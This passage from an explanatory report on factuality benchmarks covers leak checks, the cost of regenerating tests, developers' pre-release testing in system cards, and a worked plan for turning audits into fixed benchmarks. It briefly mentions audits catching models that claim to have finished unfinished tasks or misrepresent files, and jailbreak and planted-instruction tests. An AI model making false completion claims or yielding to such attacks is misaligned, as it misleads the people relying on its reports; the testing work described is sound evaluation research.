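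LiveFact also has a check for leaked questions. A language model replaces the names in a claim and its evidence with invented ones, so that "Trump" becomes "Wannetta". A model that reasons from the evidence should still give the same verdict, but one that memorized the answer may not. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the answers. Its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 99.9% on the original claims but was only 84.8% on the renamed ones. Test answers made up 30% of the training data, so a real leak would probably be much harder to spot.

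Regenerating a test costs more when its questions need several sources. For iAgentBench, a program picks topics from a database of world news and searches the web for each one. A language model turns the results into a graph of claims, a program groups the claims into themes, and a language model writes questions that need facts from at least two themes. Dammu and colleagues say they must pay for the searching, graph building and writing again for each new period, but they don't give a figure. Testing is also expensive, so they used 500 random questions from each benchmark.

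The extra work seems to produce questions that a single search is less likely to answer. With search results in the prompt, four models got 66% to 74% right on SimpleQA and 53% to 65% on iAgentBench. Without search results, every model scored higher on iAgentBench than on SimpleQA.

Like other refreshed tests, neither benchmark follows up on a particular model's mistakes.

### How developers test factuality before release

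In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a system card, which describes how the company tested a model before release. Neither card reports an adaptive test of the model's knowledge about the world, although both companies use automated testers for other kinds of behaviour.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. This method has the advantage of using questions from real use, but users can flag only the errors they notice, so a convincing falsehood may never get into the test.

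OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage, because the conversations were selected because older models failed them. Phang and colleagues found the same handicap for models targeted by a test. OpenAI published so little about the test that it is hard to judge how much this matters. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the card doesn't even give the number of test items.

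Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on a fixed set, the public questions of AA-Omniscience, where Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57 on the usual scale. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, also lists SimpleQA Verified and a test in 12 languages based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Google DeepMind's public measure, the FACTS suite, is also a fixed set of questions, though the company may use different tests internally.

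Anthropic runs a large automated audit of behaviour. Two investigator models each work through about 2,100 instructions, for a total of roughly 4,100 investigations per target model. Among other things, they look for cases where the model misrepresents a file or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. A judge can check for these errors against the conversation itself. Checking for errors about the world requires an outside answer key, which may be why developers have been slower to automate the search for them.

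OpenAI's tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model, come closer to combining adaptive and fixed testing. In one test, automated attackers read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. In another, OpenAI collected prompts that attacker models had written to defeat GPT models and gave the same fixed set to old and new models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. The company has also retired two older tests of resistance to planted instructions because recent models were already scoring near the maximum on them.

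### Turning an audit into a benchmark

The same approach could work for facts. After people check the failures from an audit, those cases can become the questions in a fixed benchmark.

Suppose a research group audits models A, B and C with 1,000 cases each, and the models fail 120, 200 and 300 cases respectively. At FACT-AUDIT's price, the three audits cost $75 in total.

People then review all 620 failures, which costs $1,860 at $3 each. They should look up each answer before seeing the agents' verdict, so it doesn't sway them. They reject 124 cases because the key is wrong or the claim is unclear, and remove another 96 that are near duplicates. That leaves 400 cases: 80 from A's audit, 130 from B's and 190 from C's.

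The group freezes these cases and gives all 400 to every model. It can't rank the models by their totals, because A is bound to do badly on the 80 cases chosen for its failures. To compare A and B, the group uses only the 190 cases from C's audit. If A misses 57 of them (30%) and B misses 76 (40%), the ten-point gap is only just larger than chance would explain, so a serious comparison would need more cases. A new model, D, can answer all 400, but to compare it fairly with A, the group should use only the 320 cases from the audits of B and C.

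The group publishes a random half of the cases and keeps the other half private. A year later, model E scores 92% on the public half and 74% on the private half. With 200 cases in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points, so E has probably trained on the public cases, and the group retires them. Swapping the names in the cases, as LiveFact does, would provide a second check for cases that come with evidence. It wouldn't work for closed-book cases, because the names are part of what the model has to know.

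Private cases can also leak, because the developer receives them whenever someone tests its model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained them. A group that can't get an exception to data retention should treat its private half as used up after a few rounds of testing.

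The remaining cases are saturated when the number that the best models fail is barely higher than the number of faulty answer keys the reviewers probably missed. The group then starts again with an audit of the newest models. It should include some of the old private cases in the new set, so that people can tell whether a lower score means a worse model or a harder test.

Existing projects do most of these steps separately. AutoBencher searches adaptively and produces a fixed set. On Dynabench, people check each apparent failure. StressEval turned one model's failures into a test for ten models, although people checked only a sample. Artificial Analysis keeps some AA-Omniscience questions private and removes those that have become too easy. No project seems to have combined all the steps for factual questions. Review would cost the most, but in this example the reviewed set costs less than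 $2,000, and testing another model on it would cost only a few dollars.
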